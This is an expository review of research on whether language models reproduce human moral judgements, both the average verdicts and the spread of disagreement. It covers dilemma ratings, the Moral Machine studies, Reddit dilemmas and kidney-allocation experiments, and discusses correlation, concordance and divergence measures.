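Repeated answers let us estimate how much of the spread in moral judgements comes from lasting differences between people. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, the correlation between a dilemma's first and second ratings averaged 0.66. If people's underlying views stay the same over the week between ratings, and temporary influences on the two ratings are unrelated, this correlation equals the share of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) that comes from lasting differences between people.

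The following illustrative split uses the correlation from the study and an assumed total variance of 4, which is a standard deviation of two points on the seven-point scale.

| Part of the spread | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences between people | 2.64 | 66% |
| Changes within one person | 1.36 | 34% |
| Total | 4.00 | 100% |

The second row includes mood, carelessness, misreading and real changes of mind, which two rounds of ratings cannot separate. Even so, the split shows why varied answers from a model are not enough. A model whose answers varied from run to run as much as one person's do from week to week would still have only a third of the human variance, and none of the lasting disagreement between people.

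The split also limits how well anything could predict one person's ratings. A perfect measure of her lasting view would correlate with her next rating at about 0.81, the square root of 0.66. Her own rating from last week correlates with it at 0.66. A proxy that reached 0.66 would predict her next rating as well as last week's rating does, so researchers shouldn't judge it against a correlation of 1.

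### Should a proxy copy the variation?

Whether the variation is noise depends on what the answers are for. If a hospital wants to predict the results of a public survey, it needs all the variation, including the careless answers, because the real survey will contain them. If it wants to know how many people actually hold a minority view, it needs to remove the variation caused by careless answers. Suppose everybody favours patient A over patient B but gives the wrong answer one time in ten. The survey, and any language model that reproduced it perfectly, would show 10% support for patient B, although B has no supporters.

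Copying this variation is a problem for a program that gives advice. Boerstler and colleagues imagine a doctor who wants to share medical resources equally among hospitals one day and to treat as many patients as possible the next, though nothing relevant has changed. A program that copied this doctor would treat similar patients differently for no reason. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue more generally that two incompatible judgements about the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct. A program that copies both will therefore make some errors, but choosing between them requires knowing which one to trust.

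When someone's answer changes, the later one is sometimes the right one to follow. Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes, such as those that come from reflection, from arbitrary ones caused by fatigue or inattention. This distinction is hard to apply, even to their own data. An adviser should follow the later choices of participants who came to rely on fewer features if they had worked out what they cared about, but the earlier choices if they had just grown tired of the questions about kidneys. The choices look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues want researchers to collect people's reasons as well.

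Another approach is to ask which answers people would disown. In Boerstler and colleagues' second experiment, a window showed participants which patient they were about to choose and let them go back. They went back in fewer than 2% of trials on the repeated pairs, so slips that people notice straight away explain little of the instability. A stronger test would be to show a participant her two conflicting answers and ask which she stands by. If she picks one, the other was an error by her own standards, and an adviser can ignore it.

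She might also say that the case is too close to call. Then neither answer was a mistake, and an adviser that removed the variation would hide her view that the case is close. In the example of three drinks and four, a program trained on forced choices would give the kidney to the lighter drinker every time, because of a difference that most people don't think should decide the matter. An adviser doesn't have to flip a coin itself, but it should tell the doctor that most people would flip one.

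## Do models reproduce the average human verdict?

Much of the interest in language models as proxies goes back to Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023). In *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?*, they had GPT-3.5 rate 464 vignettes that people had already rated. The model's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.95.

For comparison, people's ratings of the sacrificial dilemmas described earlier correlated at only 0.66 from one week to the next. An average is easier to predict than one person's ratings because the effects of carelessness and mood largely cancel out across many people. Even so, the correlation of 0.95 seemed to mean that researchers could use GPT-3.5 in place of human participants. Later studies have found similarly high correlations, but also large differences between model and human ratings.

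### What a correlation leaves out

A correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. If *x* stands for the human average on each vignette and *y* for the model's rating, the formula is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the vignettes. The formula measures every rating from the average of its own set, so adding two points to all the model's ratings changes nothing. It also divides by how widely each set varies, so doubling them changes nothing either.

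In an invented example, people and three models rate four acts on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical).

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 | Act 4 | Correlation | Average difference | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | | | |
| Stretched model | −4 | −2 | 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.5 | 0.80 |
| Shifted model | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 0.56 |
| Two-score model | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.92 |

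The stretched model's ratings correlate perfectly with people's, but they are off by 1.5 points on average. The shifted model's ratings also correlate perfectly, but it gives a neutral score to an act that people condemn. Lin's concordance correlation, in the last column, is one of several measures that would detect both faults. It is twice the covariance of the two sets of ratings, divided by the sum of their variances and the squared difference between their averages, so it reaches 1 only when the two sets are equal.

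The two-score model only sorts acts into bad and good. It gives a mildly bad act the same score as a worse one, yet its correlation with the human ratings is 0.95, the same as GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 may have done more than sort, but the correlation alone can't show that it did. High correlations are easy to get when a set of vignettes mixes cruel acts with kind ones, because most of the variation in the human ratings is between those two groups.

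Agreement looks weaker when the cases are harder and the measure is stricter. In *MoCa*, Nie and colleagues (2023) found less than 50% agreement between people and models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions about what is morally permissible. This is compatible with the 0.95 correlation, because a model can rank theft, lying and rescue as people do and still disagree with them on cases near the line between permissible and impermissible.

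### Good acts too good, bad acts too bad

Matthew Grizzard led a study in *Scientific Reports* that looked directly at the gaps between human and model ratings. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), his team used 60 situations involving moral, immoral and neutral behaviour. They compared average ratings from 940 people with predictions from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 (an early GPT-3.5 model) and GPT-4o. The correlations were again high, but the model ratings differed clearly from the human averages in 52 of the 60 situations.

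The human averages are precise because there were so many raters, so even a modest gap between model and human ratings can be statistically significant. The direction of the errors is therefore more informative than their number. The models rated bad acts as worse than people did and good acts as better, which is the stretching in the table. They also rated neutral acts as better than people did, so a researcher using them to find out which behaviour people regard as morally indifferent would have got the wrong answer, even if the models ordered the situations well.

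The models also reused the same few scores. Across the 60 situations, one model gave only nine different scores and the other gave 16, whereas the human averages took 57 different values. With nine scores, nearly seven situations share each one on average. Stretching alone would be easy to correct. If people rated twenty vignettes and the model's ratings ran twice as far from zero, a researcher could halve the model's ratings of the rest. But no rescaling can recover the differences people saw between situations that the model scored the same.

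Some of this contrast arises because the average of hundreds of ratings is usually a figure such as 2.37, which another average is unlikely to match exactly. A model asked for a number tends to give a round one. Taking the weighted mean of the model's probabilities for each score, as Wu and Shi did, would give finer values, but they might still be in the wrong order.

### Changing a few words

In 2025, another group of researchers tested whether models still match people's judgements after small changes to the text. They altered a few words in each of 30 moral vignettes so that the meaning changed considerably. They had 374 people in the United States rate either the original or the altered versions on the scale from −4 to 4. They gave four models the same instructions, along with some rated examples, and repeated each query ten times. The instructions said that some of the behaviour would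 seem bizarre and that this was not a mistake.

The table shows the average rating before and after the change for three of the vignettes.

| Original act | Altered act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | Campaigning to free rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | Setting traps to kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
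| Leaving children in a car for two hours on a hot day | Leaving them there for two seconds | −3.35 → −1.87 | −3.90 → −3.65 |

On the original vignettes, all four models' ratings had correlations of at least 0.97 with human ratings. On the altered ones, the highest correlation was 0.64, for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. Human ratings changed by an average of 2.2 points when the wording changed, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.18 for Llama. The fourth model, Centaur, is a version of Llama with further training on people's answers in psychology experiments. Its ratings changed by 1.25 points, hardly more than Llama's, so the extra training did little to help here.

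The fall in the correlations exaggerates the problem. People's average ratings of the original acts were mostly close to −3 or 3, so a model could achieve a very high correlation just by separating good acts from bad ones. Most of the altered acts had averages nearer the middle of the scale, where that separation raises the correlation less. The size of the changes in ratings is better evidence of the problem. In the case about the prisoners, people's average rating changed by almost four points, while GPT-4o-mini's rating did not change.

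Some of the alterations were also very strange. One had a person rescuing a tree from an injured kitten, and a model accustomed to users' typing errors might treat this as a mistake and rate the sensible version. People were also unsure about such items, and their ratings varied more than for the originals. But other altered items were not strange, such as killing rats or a politician spending tax money on extending his city instead of his home. GPT-4o-mini rated the city version −3.63, almost as bad as its −3.88 for the home version, while people's ratings rose from −3.09 for the home version to about zero for the city version.

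The researchers attributed this to models generalising from similar wording rather than similar meaning. If the training text contains these vignettes, or others very like them, a model can give the usual verdict without taking account of the word that matters. Alternatively, these models may simply have been weak. GPT-4o-mini is a small, cheap model, and all four models have underlying designs from 2024 or earlier. The two models built on Llama changed their ratings more than twice as much as GPT-4o-mini did, which suggests that the problem is more severe in some language models than in others.

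Testing current models on the same 60 texts would help to decide between the two explanations. If the earlier models failed only because they were weak, current ones should react to the changes much as people do. If familiar wording caused the failure, current models should still fail when a researcher alters a well-known vignette in a new way. The researchers concluded that language models in general do not simulate human psychology, but their results are best read as a finding about models from 2023 and 2024.

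### Adding a reason to break a rule

Newer models do respond to small changes in a vignette, though not always as people do. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* tested 22 models in November 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each dilemma offers a choice between keeping a moral rule and breaking it. In one, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. Three other versions each change one detail:

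- The *consequence* version adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes.
- The *emotion* version adds the hostages' terrified screams on a recording.
- The *relationship* version replaces the hostages with "your family".

Each model received each version 60 times, with variations in the form of the question and the order of the two answers. The edits made nearly all the models more likely to choose breaking the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. Replacing a stranger with a relative changes only a word or two, so these models did respond to small edits. However, this test is easier than the one with the prisoners, because each edit adds a reason to break the rule and none reverses the meaning of the act.

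The survey of 132 people covered 20 of the dilemmas, and each participant saw only one version of each. In the basic versions, 57% of answers favoured breaking the rule. The relationship version raised this share by about 12 percentage points, the emotion version by 10.5 and the consequence version by 8. For most models, the consequence version produced the largest increase, possibly because it states the argument for breaking the rule in words, while the others rely on the reader's feelings. Participants were also told to go with their gut feeling, which may have led them to give emotion and family ties more weight than they would have when weighing consequences.

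It is less certain that people respond most to relationships, because the 95% confidence intervals for the three human increases largely overlap (5 to 19, 4 to 18 and 4 to 13 points). Their order could easily be different in a second survey.

The study classified people's verdict on the basic version of each dilemma as favouring breaking the rule if more than 60% chose to break it, favouring keeping it if fewer than 40% did, and divided otherwise. It applied the same limits to each model's probability of breaking the rule. GPT-4o-mini, the best of the 22 models, matched the human verdict on 13 of the 20 dilemmas, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched it on ten.

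These figures are far from the 0.95 that started the debate, but a new group of people would not have matched all 20 either. If the participants were evenly divided among the four versions, about 33 people judged each one, which gives each share a standard error of nearly nine percentage points. Chance alone could easily move a dilemma from "divided" to one of the other classes. Without a second human sample, we can't say how many more than 13 dilemmas a perfect proxy would have matched.

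A model that matched people on the basic dilemmas did not necessarily change its answers where people changed theirs. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, agreed with people on only seven of the 20 dilemmas, but its changes followed the human changes fairly well in the consequence and emotion versions, with rank correlations of 0.52 and 0.61. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the correlation in the relationship version was 0.09. With 20 dilemmas, a rank correlation below about 0.45 is hard to distinguish from zero, and most of the correlations were lower than that. The comparison gives little support to the idea that a model that passes a test on standard vignettes will also predict how an experimental change affects people's answers.

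Newer models may be moving away from the human average on such dilemmas. Across the full set, 19 of the 22 models usually kept the rule, and most developers' more recent releases kept it more firmly. The people surveyed broke it slightly more often than not. They did not represent humanity as a whole, since 86% had a European cultural background and 71% were under 35, but this does not obviously explain why they were more willing than the models to break the rule.

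### Who should a driverless car save?

The largest human sample for this kind of comparison comes from an online game. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad and colleagues, 2018) collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. In each scenario, a driverless car could not avoid an accident, and the player chose who would die. The characters varied in number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and included pets, passengers and pedestrians crossing against the signal.

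Researchers measure the effect of each feature as the average change in the probability that people spare a character when that feature changes and the others vary at random. If people spare humans 80% of the time and pets 20% of the time, the effect of being human is 0.6, which is close to the actual result. An effect of zero means that the feature makes no difference, and a negative effect means that people prefer the other side.

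bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, calculated these effects for 52 models of 2023 and 2024, using between 5,000 and 50,000 scenarios for each. Many of the models shared people's main preferences for sparing humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. They often held them much more strongly. For GPT-4, both effects were above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for people. Its preference for pedestrians over passengers was 0.5, against 0.1 for people.

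Part of this exaggeration follows from how the measure works. If 80% of people spare the human, a model that always gives the majority's answer spares the human in 100% of cases, so its effect is 1.0 instead of 0.6. A model can therefore be right about what most people would do and still misstate the average, because it never gives the minority's answer. The next section looks at this lack of disagreement.

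This explanation doesn't fit other differences, because the models preferred the opposite side from people. People slightly favoured fit characters over overweight ones, while GPT-4 and most versions of GPT-4o slightly favoured the overweight. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet spared passengers more often than pedestrians. GPT-4o did favour the young over the old, as people did, but its effect was only 0.2, compared with 0.5 for people.

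To give each model a single score, bin Ahmad and Takemoto took the difference between its effect and the human effect for each of nine features, squared the differences, added them up and took the square root. The result is a distance, so a lower score means closer agreement with people. A model that missed every feature by 0.3 would have a distance of 0.9.

| Model | Distance from people |
|---|---|
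| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 0.6 |
| Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3, 70B | 0.7–0.8 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.9–1.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.2 |
| Llama models of 1–8B, mostly | 1.2–1.6 |
| Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | about 2.0 |

A program that flips a coin in every scenario has no preferences, so all nine of its effects are zero, and its distance from the human effects is about 1.1. Claude 3 Opus was slightly further from people than the coin, and GPT-4o was only a little closer. These results partly reflect the measure, which depends on the strength of a preference as well as its direction. A model that always saves the human misses the human effect by 0.4 and a coin misses it by 0.6, although the model always agrees with most people and the coin does so only half the time. For researchers who care about the majority's choice, counting how often a model makes that choice is a better measure, and the distance is useful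 only when the strength of the preference matters.

Updates did not reliably bring models closer to people. GPT-4o was further away than GPT-4, and the distance for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama rose from 0.8 to 1.6 between versions 3 and 3.1. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Larger open models were generally closer to people than smaller ones, but that comparison included only 23 models.

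*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) repeated the test on 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to about a trillion parameters. Distance from people scaled as model size to the power −0.10, so a model ten times as large was about 21% closer. The fitted line gives a distance of about 1.4 at one billion parameters, 0.9 at 100 billion and 0.7 at a trillion. By that line, models with fewer than about ten billion parameters would be no closer to people than the coin. Halving the distance would take roughly a thousand times as many parameters, an increase few developers could make to a model that is already large.

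Size, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for only half of the variation between models. Models that write out extended reasoning before they answer were closer to people than others of the same size, especially among the smaller ones. Release date made no difference once Takemoto had allowed for size and reasoning. But 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, a short period for detecting a trend, and the sizes of the proprietary models are estimates. The results give no strong reason to expect a model to match the human average just because it is new, and they don't show how close the largest models of late 2026 would come to it.

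### When the average is matched

Models come closest to the average human verdict when people largely agree, the vignette is of a familiar kind, and the researcher needs only a verdict or a ranking. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that, in favourable conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 gave the same label as the majority of human annotators in 88% to 89% of cases. Several models exceeded 90% agreement on questions of common-sense morality. Agreement was lower on questions of justice, where two open models with 27 billion parameters reached only 73%.

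The models probably agreed with the majority less often than a typical annotator did, even though agreement among the annotators was also 88%. If nine in ten people give the same verdict, a person agrees with the majority 90% of the time but with another person only 82% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for one person's repeated answers. So if the 88% describes agreement between pairs of annotators, a typical annotator would have agreed with the majority more than 88% of the time. The stretching that Grizzard's team found also doesn't show up in labels, because "wrong" and "extremely wrong" count as the same answer.

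When people are divided, there may be no average verdict worth matching. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* describes a trolley problem with three options, which bilingual students whose first language was Persian had answered in an earlier study. About 39% chose to do nothing, 34% to flip a switch and 27% to push a man. ChatGPT-4 and Claude Sonnet both chose the switch, which was only five percentage points less popular among the students than doing nothing. A model that chose to do nothing would still have disagreed with most of them. Here a researcher needs all three percentages, which one answer from a model can't supply.

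The average also depends on who was surveyed. Most of the Moral Machine's players came from Western countries, as Takemoto notes, so a model that is close to their average may be far from another population's. PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* describes a study that compared national surveys of moral values with models' estimates of them. The estimates were least accurate for countries in the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa, and in most countries they were too low for values such as equality and purity. The researchers then surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, and prompted the models in the same local languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu. The models still underestimated the values of non-Western populations, so translating the question was not enough to obtain the local average.

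## Do models reproduce the disagreement between people?

Suppose 70 out of 100 people think it acceptable to break a promise to a friend to sit with a sick aunt, and the other 30 think it wrong. A model asked the question 100 times answers "acceptable" 98 times and "wrong" twice. It matches the majority verdict, but a researcher who treated its answers as a survey would conclude that hardly anybody objects. Full distributional agreement would also require the shares to match, and here the model's share of "acceptable" answers is 28 percentage points too high.

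### Measuring the mismatch

The 28 points are the *absolute difference in shares*, the simplest measure of distributional agreement. With three or more verdicts, researchers add up each verdict's absolute difference and halve the total, because an answer missing from one verdict appears under another and is counted twice.

*Entropy* measures how mixed a single set of answers is. If p is the share of answers that give each verdict, the entropy is

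H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is zero bits when all the answers are the same, and one bit when there are two equally common verdicts. The people's answers about the promise have an entropy of 0.88 bits, and the model's have 0.14 bits.

*Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how much the model's answers differ from people's. It is Σ p log₂(p/q), where p is the share of people who give each verdict and q is the share of the model's answers that give it. The divergence is very large if the model almost never gives a verdict that many people give, and infinite if the model never gives it.

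| | Acceptable | Wrong | Points misplaced | Entropy (bits) | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 30% | | 0.88 | |
| Near-unanimous model | 98% | 2% | 28 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 20 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Reversed model | 30% | 70% | 40 | 0.88 | 0.49 |

The reversed model has exactly the same entropy as people but gets the majority wrong, so entropy alone can't show that a model resembles people. The coin, which contains no information about promises, is closer to people than the near-unanimous model is on both measures of distance. A model's distance from people therefore means little unless we compare it with a coin's distance on the same cases.

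### "Correct answers" to questions of opinion

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, tried to repeat 14 psychology experiments with GPT-3.5, running each about 1,000 times. They could not analyse six of the experiments as planned because nearly every run gave the same answer to a key question. They called this the "correct answer" effect, and counted an answer as "correct" if at least 99% of the runs gave it. The human figures in the table come from Many Labs 2, a project that had repeated the same experiments with thousands of people.

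| Answer | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, options in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a man in front of a trolley to save five is permissible | 17% | 0% | under 1% |
| A chairman deserves the most blame for a harmful side effect of his decision | 49% | 100% | 94% |
| A chairman deserves the most praise for a helpful side effect | 1% | over 99% | 4% |
| My politics are liberal | 38% | 0% | over 99% |

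Six of the nine uniform answers stayed the same when the researchers reversed the order of the options. In the last two rows of the table, almost all the runs switched to the opposite end of the scale because they picked the last option in both orders. A model can therefore give the same answer a thousand times even when that answer depends on the order of the options. The trolley answer was more stable, staying at 100% even when persona prompts randomly varied the respondent's age, religion, education and other characteristics.

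Models other than GPT-3.5 showed the same effect. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight studies with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. In seven of the eight, the models' answers varied less on average than people's. In one study, a chairman's decision either harms or helps the environment as a side effect. People tend to call the harm intentional and the help unintentional, and three of the four models gave those answers every time.

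Too little variation in a model's answers makes experimental effects look larger than they are. Psychologists often report an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If two versions of a story differ by one point and people's standard deviation is two points, d is 0.5. If a model's answers show the same one-point difference but have a standard deviation of half a point, d is 2. A moderate effect then looks very large, even though the model's averages are right.

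One exception was a study of whether somebody had validly consented to a medical procedure, sex or a police search, where GPT-4's ratings varied more than people's. Almeida and colleagues had raised its temperature above the default to get more varied answers, but the same setting did not produce human-like variety in most of the other studies.

Newer models still concentrate their answers on one option. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas with a seven-point scale and measured the probability each model assigned to its most likely answer. The average was 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 0.69 for DeepSeek-V3.2, the lowest of the eight. GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max were also among the most concentrated, and on more than 60% of the dilemmas their most likely answer was at one end of the scale or the other. The study examined how models respond to social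 pressure and did not compare these figures with human ratings, so it does not show how far this concentration departs from the spread of people's answers.

### Everyday dilemmas

The largest direct comparison is *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026). It uses 1,618 dilemmas posted in the second half of 2024 to the same Reddit forum that Yudkin and colleagues used, where people ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The dilemmas drew 51,776 human verdicts, an average of 32 each. For each dilemma, ten models each gave a verdict and a rationale as many times as people had answered. The paper measures the absolute difference between each model's share of "acceptable" verdicts and the human share.

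Each post was rewritten by GPT-4o-mini as a neutral story before the models judged it, partly because the models might have seen the posts in training and partly because they tended to side with whoever was telling the story. On the original posts, the divergence between models and people was 0.12 when more than 90% of commenters supported the poster, but over 0.35 when more than 90% were against. On the rewritten posts, the figures were 0.12 and 0.14.

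| Model | Average difference from people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| o1 | 23 |
| o3-mini | 24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25 |
| Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29 |
| Llama 3 70B, Qwen 1.5 72B | 31 |
| Mistral Large | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 33 |
| DBRX Instruct | 34 |

These results are poor, because the best models were barely closer to the human share than a coin flip would be, and most were further away. The dataset has about equal numbers of dilemmas at each level of consensus from an even split to unanimity, so on the average dilemma about 75% of people are on one side. A coin flip would miss the human share by about 25 points on average, and so would a program that always gave the majority's verdict. A second group of 32 people would have missed by only about eight points, through chance alone.

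However, the models did best on the dilemmas where people hardly disagreed, which is where the coin would do worst. When at least 90% of people agreed, the models came close to the human shares, while the coin would miss by about 45 points. On the most divided dilemmas, the GPT models missed by about 34 points, while the coin would miss by only about five. If 55% of people find an act acceptable, a 34-point miss means the model approves of it either 89% or 21% of the time.

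Too little variety explained only part of the error. At temperature zero, where a model nearly always gives its most likely answer, GPT-4o-mini was off by 34 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 41. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would have been off by 25, so both models must often have given the minority's verdict. Adding random variation would make those answers more mixed, but the minority's verdict would still be the most common.

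Some of the gap may come from the rewriting, because people judged only the original posts. Russo and colleagues checked whether readers of the two versions understood the same facts, and the readers' answers to questions about the story agreed 86% to 92% of the time. But the models were asked to judge "the main actor", who is not always obvious. In one rewritten story, a supervisor files a disciplinary report on her younger sister, a new cashier who did not know the rule she had broken. A model might judge the cashier when the commenters had judged the supervisor, or the reverse. The models were also told to be impartial evaluators, which is different from being asked what a member of the forum would think. When Russo and colleagues instead asked the models to answer as forum users of varying age and gender, the average difference was still between 27 and 29 points.

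The human figures are also limited because they come from one English-language forum, where members choose which posts to answer and can read earlier replies first. A survey of people who answered separately might find either more or less disagreement.

### Fewer values in the explanations

Russo and colleagues also compared the values that people and models mentioned in their rationales. A program extracted 3,783 different expressions, such as "emotional well-being of your brother", and the researchers grouped these into 60 values with the help of another model and five human annotators.

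Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, including autonomy, care, respect and honesty. But the top ten made up 81.6% of the values that models mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Models neglected values such as inclusivity, convenience and child welfare.

The contrast is much smaller within a single dilemma. On a scale where 0 means that every rationale mentions the same value and 1 means that all values are equally common, people averaged 0.57 per dilemma and models 0.46. This suggests that much of the difference comes from how the values mentioned change from one dilemma to the next. People bring up punctuality in one dilemma and privacy in another, while models keep returning to autonomy and care. A researcher who used the models' rationales to learn what people care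 about would get a reasonable list of common concerns, but would miss many that arise only in particular situations.

### Who gets the kidney?

The kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues shows in more detail how models fail to reproduce the minority verdict. Its first experiment used 14 pairs of patients, described by age, daily drinks and number of dependents. The patients differed in one feature in nine pairs and in at least two in the other five. The researchers asked each model about all 14 pairs 60 times, in the order that the human participants had seen, and kept the earlier answers in the conversation.

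Of the human answers, 17.3% went against the majority's choice. The models departed from their own usual choice for a pair less often, from 0.2% of answers for Llama 3.3 70B (two of 840) to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell in between. This figure measures only how much a model's answers vary, so a model that always chose the patient whom most people reject would score zero.

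The models' unanimity sometimes depended on which patient the researchers described first. When they described patient B before patient A, Claude 3.5 Haiku's usual choice changed on five of the 14 pairs and GPT-4o's changed on one. In all of these pairs, the patients had different numbers of dependents. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices did not change.

Raising the temperature to 2 added little variety, and GPT-4o still made the same choice in all ten runs on 12 of the 14 pairs. On two pairs, however, most models' usual choice at temperatures 0 and 2 was the opposite of their choice at temperature 1. Temperature does not change which answer is most likely, so something else probably differed between those runs.

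A second experiment examined how models weigh one feature against another. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank once a month or five times a day, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. These features give eight kinds of patient, and 289 people and 30 runs of each model judged the 28 possible pairs. People generally gave age more weight than drinking, but could prefer an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had also had cancer. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 favoured the younger patient regardless of the other features, and Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash likewise favoured the lighter drinker. Dickerson and colleagues compare this to lexicographic ordering, in which one feature decides and the others only break ties, as later letters do in a dictionary.

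They take this as a sign that models reason more rigidly than people. But they compared each model with a whole crowd, which makes the evidence weaker than it looks. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed also decided by one feature and looked at the next only when the first was close. If 60% of a group puts age first and 40% puts drinking first, the group's votes will look like a balanced compromise, even though no member has made one. A model that uses single-feature rules may therefore resemble one fairly ordinary person, but it can't reproduce people's disagreement about which feature should come first.

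A third experiment used pairs of patients from Boerstler and colleagues' research, some of them chosen because they divide people. When one patient was better in every respect, the models made the same choice as the large majority of people. On several of the controversial pairs, most models favoured the patient whom most people had rejected, so a researcher using models in place of people would get the majority view wrong as well as underestimate the minority. The models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and hours of work after the transplant, and less to time on the waiting list. For many models, a patient's children or drinking habits did not outweigh a difference in criminal record.

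### Models rarely flip the coin

Dickerson and colleagues then repeated the 14 questions with a third option, flipping a coin. People used it on most of the pairs, but the models rarely did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but much less often than people.

The models might have avoided the coin because it sounds like a frivolous way to allocate a kidney. To test this, the researchers replaced it with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". The wording made some difference to Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision remained rare under all of them. People did not answer these other versions, so we don't know how far their own rate depends on the wording. (The study also trained models on human choices, which made them use the coin more, as a later section explains.)

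Even a model that matched people's forced choices perfectly would therefore hide how many of them would rather have flipped the coin.

### One respondent or a crowd?

All these studies compare many people with many runs of one model. In *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues object that repeated runs are like asking the same participant a question again and again. Psychologists usually want to know how participants differ from one another, and variation between runs does not show this. We should therefore not expect repeated runs of one model to represent the public.

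The objection explains part of the gap. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's data, lasting differences between people made up about two-thirds of the variance in ratings, and one person's answers can't contain those. But the models often vary less than even a single person does:

- **Kidney choices.** In the repeated-session studies, people departed from their own usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The models did so between 0.2% and 6.2% of the time.
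- **Ratings of dilemmas.** About half of people's ratings on a seven-point scale were the same a week later. Two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would give the same rating about 96% of the time, if its probabilities are as Wang and Koch estimated. For DeepSeek-V3.2 the figure could be as low as 48%, which is close to the human one.
- **A moral questionnaire.** Abdurahman and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a questionnaire about moral values 1,000 times. Its answers had 43 to 121 times less variance than those of people from 19 populations. One person's repeated answers should have about three times less, if the split between lasting and temporary differences is similar to that for dilemmas.

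These comparisons are rough, because the people and the models answered different questions and the people had days to change their minds. They still suggest that many models give unusually consistent answers, at least when the wording stays the same.

Combining the verdicts of several models helps only a little. When Russo and colleagues combined those of their ten models, the average difference from people was 22 points, compared with 23 for the best single model.

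Another way to simulate a group is to have each run imitate a different person. Dickerson and colleagues showed eight models 20 kidney-allocation choices by each of 132 people and asked them to predict that person's next 20. GPT-4o was right 57% of the time, slightly less often than without the examples, and the best model reached 64%. A small neural network trained on the same 20 choices was right 82% of the time, so the examples contained enough information to tell people apart, but the language models made little use of it.

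Dickerson and colleagues answer the one-respondent objection by pointing out that a model deployed by an organisation answers the same kind of question over and over. They say they want to know whether its answers, taken together, match those that people would have given, and that they are not treating the model as a population. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals face a choice on which doctors split 70 to 30. If each hospital asks one local doctor, about 300 will choose the less popular patient. If they all consult the near-unanimous model from the start of this section, about 20 will.

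The objection and the reply apply to different uses of models. The objection applies to research that counts runs as participants. A thousand runs of GPT-4o are not a sample of a thousand people, and a significance test that treats them as one will make the result look far more certain than it is. This is a reason to distrust simulated surveys, and it doesn't excuse them for producing answers that vary too little. The objection also applies when a model is used as a single adviser, because it is unfair to criticise one adviser, human or artificial, for not disagreeing with itself.

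When a model's reply governs decisions that many people would otherwise make separately, its uniformity changes the outcome for every patient whom a minority of doctors would have favoured, even if its advice is reasonable in each case. Picking the less popular patient at random 30% of the time would not fix this, for the same reason that an adviser should not copy one doctor's inconsistency. Dickerson and colleagues recommend that such systems show several plausible choices, say how often to expect each, and let users defer a decision. The hospital would then learn that three doctors in ten would choose differently, and could decide what to do about it.

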